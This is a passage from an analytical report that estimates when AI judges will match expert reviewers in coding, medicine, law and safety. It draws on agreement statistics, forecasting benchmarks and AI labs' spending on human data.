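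- Cheap, quick ground truth. When running a program settles the question, developers can find a judge's mistakes within minutes and train it on them. When the answer is a patient's health a year later, they mostly can't.
- A standard that someone can write down. The judge then has to apply the expertise but doesn't have to supply it.
- Short outputs. A short reply has fewer places for an error to hide, and a reader can more easily see what it leaves out.
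- Agreement among experts. High agreement gives a judge clean labels to learn from, but it also sets a higher bar, so this feature could work in either direction.
- Difficulty in finding tasks that the model fails. Experts who rarely catch a model out have less left to teach it.

No study tests all five together, but several test one or two of them across different fields.

### Writing the standard down

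The best evidence on written standards comes from political science. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-sorting tasks from 14 published studies, such as deciding whether a campaign message attacks the opponent. The three authors, all PhD students, sorted 100 texts per study using a codebook of written instructions, and 13 language models did the same. Most of the texts were written by people, but the task is much like judging a chatbot's reply against a criterion.

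The students' agreement with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. Their alpha was only about 0.27 when they judged whether advice to American leaders during Cold War crises discussed the adversary's domestic politics. The codebook was then rewritten with clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include, and guidance for mixed cases. When everyone sorted the same texts again, the students' alpha rose to 0.64, and the alpha between several recent models and the students was 0.54 to 0.64.

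The students had written the new rules themselves and were reading the texts for a second time, which probably explains some of their improvement but can't explain the models' improvement in the same way. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer rules, so a written standard helps only a judge that can follow it.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* used GPT-5.4-mini as a judge both with and without a written standard. With the standard, it checked proposed formulas against a list of requirements, such as that a quantity never becomes negative, and could run each formula to test them. It agreed with the majority of five researchers on 92% of 892 checks. In a separate experiment, it picked the best of five formulas from its own attempts, without feedback from the grader. In 60% of cases, another of the five was at least as good as its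 choice on both accuracy and scientific validity, and better on one of them. The comparison is imperfect because the grader measured accuracy on data that the model couldn't see when choosing. The results still suggest that a model can apply a checklist about as well as a researcher and yet be a poor judge without one.

The judge also needs to apply the standard one small question at a time. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) splits the assessment of a legal argument into separate issues. Using these rubrics, models from OpenAI and Google agreed with lawyers at an alpha of 0.62 to 0.74. Judges that gave one overall rating did less well, even though their prompt included the court's judgment and the rubric. The length of the document may therefore matter less than the size of the question. For example, the judge in *APEX-Agents* read long files but applied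 only short true-or-false criteria, and it almost always matched the experts.

### One grader across 44 occupations

The broadest comparison of an AI judge with experts is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected real work tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and software development. For 220 of the tasks, people from the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI also trained a grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons.

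The GPT-5 grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, about five points less often than two experts agreed with each other (70.8%). These percentages give half credit when one rater calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The GPT-5 grader's margin over that baseline was at most about three quarters of the experts' margin.

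Patwardhan and colleagues don't report agreement by occupation, and with only five tasks per occupation, the figures would be too noisy to rank. But the tasks their grader couldn't reliably handle bear on what predicts the order. There were 12 of these among the 220, and three were software tasks that needed extra downloads or programming languages other than Python. Software can be checked against ground truth faster than work in the other professions, but the grader couldn't run those checks on these three tasks. That limitation is easy to fix, but it shows that a quick check helps only if the grader can run it.

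Both agreement figures were highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of tasks, and current models are far more capable. Experts comparing current models' work with a professional's would presumably agree less than 71% of the time, and the comparisons would be harder for the grader too. A gap measured on one generation of models may therefore not hold for the next. The grader also agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's own stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to self-preference.

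### Texts that split the models also split the experts

PhD students are not specialists in every subject, so Nakamura and colleagues recruited two political scientists who specialised in climate security and three who specialised in World Bank lending conditions. For each subject, the specialists labelled the ten texts on which the 13 models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least.

| Who is compared | Texts the models agreed on | Texts that split the models |
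|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93% | 60% |
| A specialist and a model | 90% | 56% |
| A specialist and a student | 90% | 56% |
| A specialist and a crowd worker | 68% | 66% |

Every label was a yes or a no, so random answers would agree about 50% of the time. On texts where the models disagreed, the specialists' agreement was not much higher, despite their training.

The models' 56% on these texts means little, because 13 models that split almost evenly on a text can agree with anyone only about half the time on average, whatever the right answer is. The specialists' 60% is more informative, because nobody chose the texts by how specialists would label them. But each column covers only 20 texts, so the crowd workers' apparent lead in the second column could easily be due to chance.

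A company could therefore find the replies that need human attention cheaply by having several models judge every reply and sending experts only the ones the models disagree on. The experts would often disagree on these too, so asking them to clarify the rule would be more useful than collecting another judgment. This method misses errors that all the models share, and even on the easier texts a model and a specialist gave different labels about one time in ten.

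### Why crossover can come early where experts agree least

Suppose two experts each choose the better of two reports, and each is right with probability q, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree 58% of the time, q is only 0.70, so an AI judge can match their accuracy while being wrong three times in ten.

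In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built a system that proposes unusual research ideas, and an automated pipeline developed the ideas into experiments and written reports. Fifty people with graduate degrees and a background in computing or AI each compared one pair of reports, five people to a pair. Two experts agreed 58% of the time. The judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, so it appeared to have passed crossover by ten points.

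With only ten pairs of reports, the judge's true rate of agreement with the experts could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. A perfect judge would agree with these experts 70% of the time, while one that was right only 60% of the time would agree with them 54% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with both a perfect judge and one that is worse than the experts.

In the study of scientific laws, by contrast, the five researchers had an average kappa of 0.87 with each other on whether a formula met the scientific requirements. If passes and failures were about equally common, this implies each researcher was right about 97% of the time. The judge's kappa with their majority verdict, which is easier to agree with than a single researcher's, was 0.82. Narrowly missing this very high bar is much better evidence of skill than clearing the low one set by the research reports.

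The political science tasks fit the same pattern. In the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the students' alpha was 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44, so each of these models agreed with the students more than the students agreed with each other. Sorting the tasks by the students' agreement exaggerates this contrast, because tasks on which they disagreed by chance end up in the second group. But the arithmetic would produce some contrast even without that effect.

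Low agreement among experts also makes a judge harder to improve, because its training labels contradict each other. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* reports that on the Thai bar exam questions where no model reproduced the minority's reading, more capable models came no closer to it. It also reports that choosing the judge with the highest agreement would build the majority's reading into the benchmark. A judge can therefore match experts early on a contested question and then stop improving.

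### Judges passed crowd workers first

On some tasks, AI judges already do better than ordinary paid raters but still worse than experts. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small open-weight judges on the news summaries that Narayanan analysed, which three experts and five crowd workers had rated. The figures below are alphas. They compare the judges and the crowd's median rating with the median of three experts, and a single expert with the median of the other two.

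| Criterion | One expert | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Crowd median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.35 |
| Coherence | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Fluency | 0.57 | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.39 |
| Relevance | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.06 |

Both judges did far better than the crowd workers on consistency, coherence and relevance. They beat the single expert only on relevance, where the experts agreed least. The judges have a slight advantage because the median of three experts is a little easier to match than the median of two. But these experts could see each other's scores, which makes the single expert harder to beat.

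Fluency is the exception, probably because of the instructions. The median expert score was full marks for 86% of the summaries, while the judges gave much lower scores. Under their rubric, summaries should have no formatting problems, but every summary in the collection was in lower case. The experts evidently ignored this, while the judges may have applied the rule literally. Writing down a standard can make a judge less accurate if the standard omits an exception that every expert takes for granted.

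Haldar and colleagues also found that some of the shortfall came from how the judges reported their assessments. They trained a simple statistical model on 1,280 summaries to predict the experts' ratings from the judge's internal activity. On the remaining 320, this raised Gemma's alpha from −0.42 to 0.56 for fluency and from 0.50 to 0.68 for coherence. A developer with some expert labels could close this kind of gap quickly, without a more capable model.

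Newer judges also outperform lay people on emotional support, a harder and more sensitive task. Chi and colleagues compared the averaged ratings of about three lay people per reply with the trained raters' average. The lay ratings had a kappa of 0.53 on soothing, 0.51 on reframing and 0.41 on endorsement, while both judges reached at least 0.63. This evidence gives a company good reason to replace its crowd workers with models, but it doesn't justify replacing the clinicians.

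### When experts struggle to find failures

Experts are finding it harder to set tasks that models can't do, another sign that they are losing their lead. In *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, a 2025 interview in The Information, an expert who helped train OpenAI's models said he could think of three or four linguistics tasks a week that o3 couldn't do. With its successor, GPT-5, he could think of only one or two.

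This evidence comes from one person in one field, and linguistics may be an unusually good subject for a language model. He may also have used up his best ideas on o3, so a colleague starting fresh might still have found four a week. The count also measures whether the model can answer questions, while crossover depends on whether it can judge answers. A better measure would be the average number of hours experts need per accepted task, across many people in each field, including newcomers.

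Hard tasks have not run out in every domain. In coding, even the leading models still score below 50% on FrontierCode 2.0. Experts also don't have to invent every hard task themselves. For the study of scientific laws, AI agents invented new variants of published equations and hid them inside simulators. GPT-6 fully recovered the hidden equation in only 42% of the problems. The simulator provides the right answer, so experts mainly have to check that the problem makes sense. Where such simulators are possible, models and the judges trained on the results may improve just as fast even if experts contribute fewer ideas.

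### Crossover and human sign-off

Crossover means that a model matches experts on average, which doesn't settle who should sign off on a particular decision and take responsibility for it. Suppose two doctors disagree so often about a type of referral that each must be wrong 30% of the time. A model with the same error rate has crossed over, but a hospital that let it decide alone would still get 30% of those referrals wrong. Getting a second opinion or finding a better test would be more sensible. Crossover tends to come early on questions where experts often disagree, so the tasks that cross first may need human sign-off for longer than most.

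People may also rely on AI feedback before it matches expert feedback. A software team might let a slightly inferior AI reviewer approve changes to an internal script, because mistakes there do little harm and are easy to undo. The decision depends on how much harm an error would do, how soon someone would notice it, and whether the person affected can appeal. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider their grader a full substitute for experts, even though it was only five points short of them.

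### The likely order

The evidence supports a rough order for kinds of judgment, which cuts across all four professions:

1. Applying a criterion that an expert has already written. Judges are at or near crossover here in medicine and law.
2. Checking something that the judge can run or look up, such as whether code crashes or a source contains a quotation. Judges should do very well at this, but researchers have rarely measured the gap.
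3. Choosing the better of two complete pieces of professional work. GDPval's gap was five points in 2025 and has probably narrowed.
4. Deciding what the criteria should be, and noticing what an answer leaves out. Human-written rubrics still gave judges a large advantage in the studies of training.
5. Weighing risks or values on which experts themselves disagree. Judges may reach crossover early here, but it would be weak evidence of good judgment.

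A written standard is the best supported of the five predictors. Quick ground truth probably matters as much, but nobody has compared otherwise similar tasks with and without it. The table applies the predictors to the four domains.

| | Coding | Medicine | Law | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick ground truth | Yes for what the code does, no for how easy it will be to maintain | Rarely, since outcomes take time and depend on much else | For citations, but most advice never reaches a court | Rarely, since serious harm is uncommon and hard to trace |
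| Written standard | Tests and project rules cover part of it | Physicians' rubrics work well once written | Good for exams and settled law, poor for strategy | Detailed policies work well, but someone must settle disputes about values |
| Length of what the judge reads | A patch and the project around it | Short for replies, long for patient records | Often long | Usually short, though risk can build up over many messages |
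| Agreement among experts | Barely measured | Moderate | Fairly high on single criteria, low where the rules are silent | High on concrete questions, lower on how serious a risk is |
| Experts still find tasks that models fail | Yes, many | No published count | No published count | No published count |
| Likely to close first | Bugs that show when the code runs | Applying a physician's criteria | Applying a lawyer's criteria to settled law | Applying a detailed policy to ordinary conversations |
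| Likely to close last | Deciding whether to merge a change | Noticing omissions and weighing risk without a rubric | Finding the missing argument and advising on strategy | Recognising new or disguised dangers |

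## How can a date be put on the crossover?

The obvious method is to measure the agreement gap in successive years and extend the trend to zero. Two published results seem to provide such a trend. In 2024, GPT-4 was 7 percentage points behind dietitians at choosing the better of two answers. In 2025, OpenAI's GDPval grader was 5 points behind professionals from 44 occupations at choosing the better piece of work. If the gap shrinks by two points a year, it closes in about 2028.

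That date is meaningless because nobody can tell how much of the two-point difference is due to the judge. The judge improved between the two studies, but the field, task, experts and scoring also changed. The dietitians compared answers to 25 questions, while the professionals spent over an hour on each comparison and could call a tie.

Studies of how well AI judges research show how misleading such a line can be. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas* describes a 2024 experiment in which the best of five AI judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was 53.3% consistent with people's average judgment of research proposals, about 3 points below the human judges' 56.1%. In Artiles and colleagues' 2026 study of AI-written research reports, GPT-5.5 was 10 points ahead of the experts. But in Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE*, a 2026 benchmark of AI safety proposals, the best AI judge was 17 points behind them. A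 line from the 2024 result to the first of these 2026 results puts the crossover in the past, while a line to the second shows AI judges falling further behind the experts by about seven points a year.

### What a sound trend needs

A trend is sound only if nothing changes except the judge. Several experts independently assess one set of outputs, and successive models then assess the same set with the same instructions, scale and reasoning effort. The experts' agreement with each other must be calculated on the same outputs, using the same statistic as the models' agreement with the experts.

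This needn't take years, because a lab can collect the expert judgments once and run older models alongside new ones, as long as the older ones are still available. It should include at least three or four generations, because a straight line fits any two points exactly and because newer models are not always better judges, as Han and colleagues found with GPT-5's chat version.

In an invented example, a judge agrees with experts 64% of the time, its successor a year later agrees 70% of the time, and the experts agree with each other 75% of the time. Agreement can't exceed 100%, so forecasters often draw the trend line in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near its ends.

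| | Agreement | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| First judge | 64% | 0.575 |
| Its successor, a year later | 70% | 0.847 |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 1.099 |

The judge gained 0.272 in a year and needs another 0.251 to reach the crossover. At the same pace, that would take 0.251 / 0.272 = 0.92 years, or about 11 months.

The choice of curve matters little this close to the target. A straight line in percentage points gives 10 months. A more careful version gives 13 months. It allows for the experts' errors, which would limit even a perfect judge to about 85% agreement with any one expert.

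Sampling error matters far more. With 250 items, each percentage has a standard error of about three points. The next table shifts the measurements by that amount.

| First judge | Successor | Experts | Time to crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 70% | 75% | 11 months |
| 61% | 73% | 75% | 2 months |
| 67% | 67% | 75% | Never |
| 64% | 70% | 72% | 4 months |
| 64% | 70% | 78% | 18 months |

So the same study could honestly report that the crossover is two months away or that it will never happen. If the three errors were independent, estimating the date to within six months either way would take roughly 5,500 items, even if progress were linear. Using the same items throughout reduces the number somewhat, because an unusually hard batch lowers every score. But at an hour per comparison and two experts per item, 5,500 items would take 11,000 hours of expert time.

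### A target that moves

The example also assumes that the work being judged stays the same. But as models improve, they stop making obvious mistakes, and the remaining ones are harder to spot. In GDPval, experts already agreed less about the work of stronger models.

Suppose that on outputs from the second year's models, the experts agree with each other only 70% of the time and the new judge agrees with them 61% of the time. On the original outputs, the gap fell from 11 points to 5. Measured on each year's own outputs, it fell only from 11 to 9, and at that pace it would take another four and a half years to close.

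The trend on the frozen set shows whether judges are improving, and the trend on fresh outputs shows whether they are keeping up with the models they assess. A lab that wants a date for training purposes should care more about the second, but it should still track the first, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a judge has stopped improving or its job has become harder. But frozen sets become unreliable once their answers leak into training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

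### The closest thing to a real series

TASTE is unusually close to the right design. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers, who hadn't discussed the proposals with that person, favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. Nineteen models, the oldest released in October 2025, judged the same pairs under the same rubric.

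The 19 models' accuracy ranged from about 41% to 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Only the best, Claude Fable 5, scored above the range that guessing would usually produce, and only narrowly. That could be luck, because if 19 models all guessed independently on 92 pairs, the top score would average about 60%. Fable 5 probably has some skill, because its accuracy rose with reasoning effort in two formats, from 48% to 60% and from 46% to 58%. The other 18 models show no trend to extrapolate, so TASTE shows a gap of 17 points but gives no basis for estimating when it might close.

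It also shows how much a score can change without a new model. More reasoning effort alone raised Fable 5's score by 12 points, twice the yearly gain in the invented example. On 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, models improved by 17 points when Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt. The models had been rewarding proposals for answering it well, which the rubric told them not to do. If later models were tested with a better prompt, the trend would include gains that came from the prompt rather than the models.

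The human figure changed just as much. Before discussion or filtering, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' 53% of the time, so an AI guessing at random would have come within three points of the human figure. Keeping only confident judgments made after discussion raised this figure to 68%, and the remaining filters raised it to 77%. These filters make sense for a benchmark that needs trustworthy labels, but they exclude the proposals researchers were unsure about, and a lab would want feedback on those too.

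*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did find a clear relationship between how capable AI judges are and how closely they agree with experts. Three experts scored 72 AI-written ideas for AI research on six qualities, including novelty, importance and soundness. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average. Five AI judges' correlations with the experts ranged from 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, to 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra. This is decent evidence that better models will make better judges of research. It isn't enough to date the crossover, because the five models come from the same period and so can't show whether judges improve over time along the same trend.

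Liu and colleagues conclude that Astra agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other. This depends on whether Astra's correlation of 0.59 is with single experts or with the average of all three, which they don't report. If it is with single experts, Astra is 0.02 ahead, which is effectively a tie given only 72 ideas. If it is with the average, the formula for averages implies that a fourth expert would reach about 0.67, so Astra would be 0.08 short. Its correlation with a single expert would then be only about 0.50, and Astra would not yet have reached the crossover.

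Astra had also generated all 72 ideas. This could have lowered or raised its agreement with the experts, because a judge may overlook the flaws in its own work or understand that work unusually well. Astra fell short of the experts only on soundness, which was also the quality the experts found hardest to agree on.

### A forecast that came roughly true

A better precedent comes from a different skill, forecasting. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Every two weeks it issues 500 questions about the probability of future events. Half the questions come from data series (for example, whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average) and half from prediction platforms.

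ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. Because forecasters answer different questions, the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty.

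In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported a forecasting score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, where lower is better. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. Extending that trend in a straight line gave parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The statistician Nate Silver had recently guessed that parity would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had guessed one to two.

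In January 2026, when the gap was 0.017, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds updated the forecast in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

| Questions | Parity forecast in October 2025 | Parity forecast in January 2026 | First reported |
|---|---|---|---|
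| From data series | June 2026 | June 2026 | May 2026 |
| From prediction platforms | March 2026 | August 2026 | July 2026 |
| Both combined | November 2026 | November 2026 | July 2026 ("likely") |

This is an impressive result for a straight line drawn through noisy data. Cowen was much closer than Silver, and the combined date fell four months before the central estimate, well inside the interval. But the interval was two years wide, and ForecastBench has advantages that expert feedback lacks, because its forecasts can be checked against events, it gets new questions by the hundred, and the human score to beat is fixed.

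The main objection to the result concerns that last advantage. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the newest systems answered entirely different questions, so the comparison relies on the difficulty adjustment. The institute acknowledges that this grows less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls the 2024 scores a snapshot and not a live competitor. The point is fair, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer.

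"Parity" here also means only that the data can't separate the AI systems from the superforecasters. For the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least this unfavourable to Cassi 41% of the time. With too few questions, the test would also fail to separate a somewhat worse system from the superforecasters.

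The systems changed as well. The October trend came from ordinary models with simple prompts and no access to news, while Cassi's system searches for information and combines several models' forecasts. It also checks its answers against the market price, and in January that step alone improved its score by nearly 0.01, more than half the remaining gap. GPT-4.5 had gone further and mostly copied the prices; its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that by August no forecaster on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the price it was given. Parity on those questions may therefore depend a good deal on the people who set the price.

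### Other tests give other dates

*AIA Forecaster* reported results statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' on ForecastBench in November 2025, eight months before the institute did. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, casts doubt on the early ones. One rested on a score of 0.108 against 0.111 over two rounds of questions that had already resolved, so the system might have found some of the answers while searching.

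The forecasting platform Metaculus runs its own contests between AI forecasting bots and professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie:

| Season | Bots against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
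| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Within a year of the first four seasons, the bots had almost caught up with the professionals. A straight line fitted to those four seasons would have predicted that they never would, because they were falling behind by about 3.5 points a quarter. Some of the swings are probably due to changes in the questions, bots and professionals between seasons. It is also unclear whether the crossover has happened, because four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer.

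People who followed the field closely had trouble too. In July 2026, the month of the institute's announcement, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extended a Metaculus trend line by hand and put the best AI systems at about 31, against 36 for top professionals. By November, the blog's author wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. In 2025, de Neufville thought the best models couldn't compete with the best forecasters on social and political questions, but a year later he considered them close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

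Some forecasters also expected an early date but doubted that it would mean much. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who said that with many systems tested every two weeks, one would eventually pass by luck. The same can happen on judge benchmarks. A company that tries 20 models and prompts on a few hundred expert labels should confirm the best result on new labels before announcing a crossover.

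### Forecasts about human input

Baig and colleagues give no date, but they expect that measuring how well models judge AI safety research will probably continue to require data from people, because nobody can check the answers mechanically. That seems right for now, given the 17-point gap and the fact that only one model was above chance, and only narrowly.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee estimate when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves, including their factories and power supply, without any human labour. This is a far more demanding milestone than matching expert feedback. Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks it will more likely than not be reached within 10 years. She expects people to automate physical and software work in parallel, and AI systems to get much better at learning unfamiliar tasks. Lee, a journalist, gives it less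 than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

Most of that disagreement has little to do with feedback. Lee's main reasons are that robots lack dexterous hands, break down too often and take years to manufacture at scale, none of which would stop a model from reviewing a contract. As Cotra recounts it, he wouldn't be surprised if the necessary *cognitive* abilities existed within 10 years. His doubts about tacit knowledge are more relevant. He points out that chip factories depend on workers' knowledge that isn't in textbooks, and a judge working without an expert's rubric has a similar problem.

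Lee also says that the software in Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but that it proved very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Making a safety judge reliable could take a similarly unpredictable amount of time after its average agreement reaches the experts' level, if the replies it still gets wrong include the dangerous ones.

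## What does spending on human data reveal about the labs' own forecasts?

AI companies know better than outsiders how their AI judges compare with experts, but they publish little about it. Some of the amounts they pay for expert work have become public, and these are a better guide to what the companies need this year than to what they expect in five years. A company that offers lawyers $400 an hour for feedback, for example, seems not to expect AI feedback to match expert feedback within months.

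### How much the labs pay

The best figures are for Mercor, the recruiter behind *APEX-Agents*. According to financial documents seen by The Information, it had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. That implies about $360 million for 2025. Makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, paid about 91% of the $614 million.

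Mercor's gross revenue includes the money it passes on to its contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, puts the contractors' share at about two thirds, so they received roughly $400 million in six months.

Most other public figures are second-hand. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) repeats Forbes's reporting on Surge, a rival of Mercor, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) repeats Forbes's reporting on Chinese labs. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a post on a recruitment company's blog, repeats an estimate from TIME. Barber and Denain cite an earlier report by The Information on Anthropic's plans.

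| Spending or revenue | Amount | Period | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor's revenue from makers of foundation models | About $560 million | First half of 2026 | Good: journalists saw financial documents |
| Surge's revenue | About $1.2 billion | 2024 | Fair: press report, relayed |
| Anthropic's spending on RL environments | Over $1 billion | Year from September 2025 | Weak: the company had discussed it |
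| Each major lab's spending on human data | Roughly $1 billion a year | 2025 | Weak: estimate, relayed |
| Six largest Chinese labs' spending with US data firms | About $500 million a year | Reported in November 2026 | Fair: press report, relayed |

These amounts overlap, since one company's revenue is another's spending, so adding them up would be a mistake.

Valuations have risen even faster. Mercor's chief executive announced in November 2026 that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025 (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* reports that the valuation of AfterQuery, a newer supplier, rose from $300 million in April 2026 to $3.2 billion in September. Scale AI was valued at over $29 billion when Meta invested in 2025, though Meta also hired its chief executive in that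 deal. Valuations mostly reflect the expectations of investors, who have not seen the labs' tests of their AI judges.

### Two OpenAI forecasts

OpenAI has given investors two forecasts of its data costs, about a year apart, and they point in opposite directions.

The Information reported OpenAI's first set of projections on 9 October 2024 in *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026* (Weinberg, 2024). TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI’s Wild Financial Position* lists $500 million for data in 2024, separate from $3 billion for training and $700 million for salaries. OpenAI expected data costs to fall to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. That article came out later but describes the $500 million as "this year", which makes the forecast look newer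 than it is.

The second forecast dates from September 2025. The Information reported that OpenAI expected its data costs, including human experts and RL environments, to rise from $1 billion in 2025 to $8 billion in 2030. The table compares both forecasts with OpenAI's revenue forecasts from about the same time. The later revenue forecasts come from The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*.

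| | October 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data costs at the start | $500 million (2024) | $1 billion (2025) |
| Data costs at the end | $200 million a year (late 2020s) | $8 billion (2030) |
| Share of revenue at the start | 12.5% | 7.7% |
| Share of revenue at the end | 0.2% | 4% |
| What "data" covers | Not defined | Includes experts and RL environments |

The two forecasts may not cover the same costs, so they don't necessarily show that OpenAI changed its mind about experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show* interpreted the falling costs in the first forecast as a sign of less reliance on outside data, then mentioned the company's licensing deals with media companies. If "data" mostly meant licences, OpenAI had made no earlier public forecast about experts. If it included experts, the company went from expecting to need fewer of them to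 expecting to need many more.

RL environments complicate the comparison further, because the $8 billion includes them and labs had hardly begun to buy them in 2024. Barber and Denain trace the current wave of these environments to OpenAI's o1 model, which came out weeks before the first forecast became public.

OpenAI's other projected costs rose too. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had raised its projected spending through 2029 by about $80 billion, to $115 billion. Even in the second forecast, data costs grow more slowly than revenue, so OpenAI planned to spend far more on data in 2030 but less per dollar of revenue. The plan is now more than a year old, and no newer one has become public.

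### Three explanations for rising spending

Labs might be spending more on human data because they expect AI feedback to remain worse than experts' for years. They might instead be buying the rubrics, tasks and graders that will let AI replace experts, in which case spending would peak shortly before experts became unnecessary. Or having more computing power might make good training tasks more valuable, and vice versa.

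The case for complements comes from Mechanize, a company that sells RL tasks. In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much computing a lab would soon use on each task:

1. The model attempts the task 64 times and writes about 500,000 tokens (pieces of words) per attempt.
2. At $15 per million tokens, the retail price of xAI's Grok 4 at the time, the 64 attempts cost $480.
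3. The lab reuses the task in about five training runs, for a total of $2,400.

A lab that paid only $100 for such a task would risk wasting $2,400 of computing to save on the smaller cost. Erdil and colleagues therefore predicted that within about a year, labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task, and that spending on data and computing would rise in proportion.

A standard formula from economics gives the same prediction. Suppose the benefit of training is C^0.9 × D^0.1, where C is the amount of computing and D the amount of good task data. The lab then benefits most by spending 90% of its budget on computing and 10% on data, whatever the price of either. When the budget doubles, spending on each doubles too. The 10% is roughly realistic. Barber and Denain cite a projection of $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, about double the 2025 figure, so the $1 billion for data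 in 2025 was about a tenth of the combined spending on computing and data.

But D measures good tasks, not expert hours. If a model could write equally good tasks for a dollar each, the lab would still want them but would stop paying experts. So the argument explains why labs pay for quality, but not why they have to get it from people, unless we also assume that models can't yet supply it.

The explanations lead to different predictions about what labs buy:

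| If labs... | They should buy | Over time |
|---|---|---|
| Expect the gap to last | Fresh judgments of each new model's outputs | Spending stays high in every field |
| Are buying the means to close it | Rubrics, tasks and graders that they can reuse | Spending in each field peaks and then falls |
| Treat tasks and computing as complements | Fewer but better tasks | The price per task rises with the computing used on it |

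### What the labs are buying

Labs have moved from generalists towards specialists. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's xAI had laid off about 500 people from its annotation team, but the company said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. By October 2026, experts made up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). We would expect this shift if labs had noticed that AI judges overtake crowd workers before they overtake experts.

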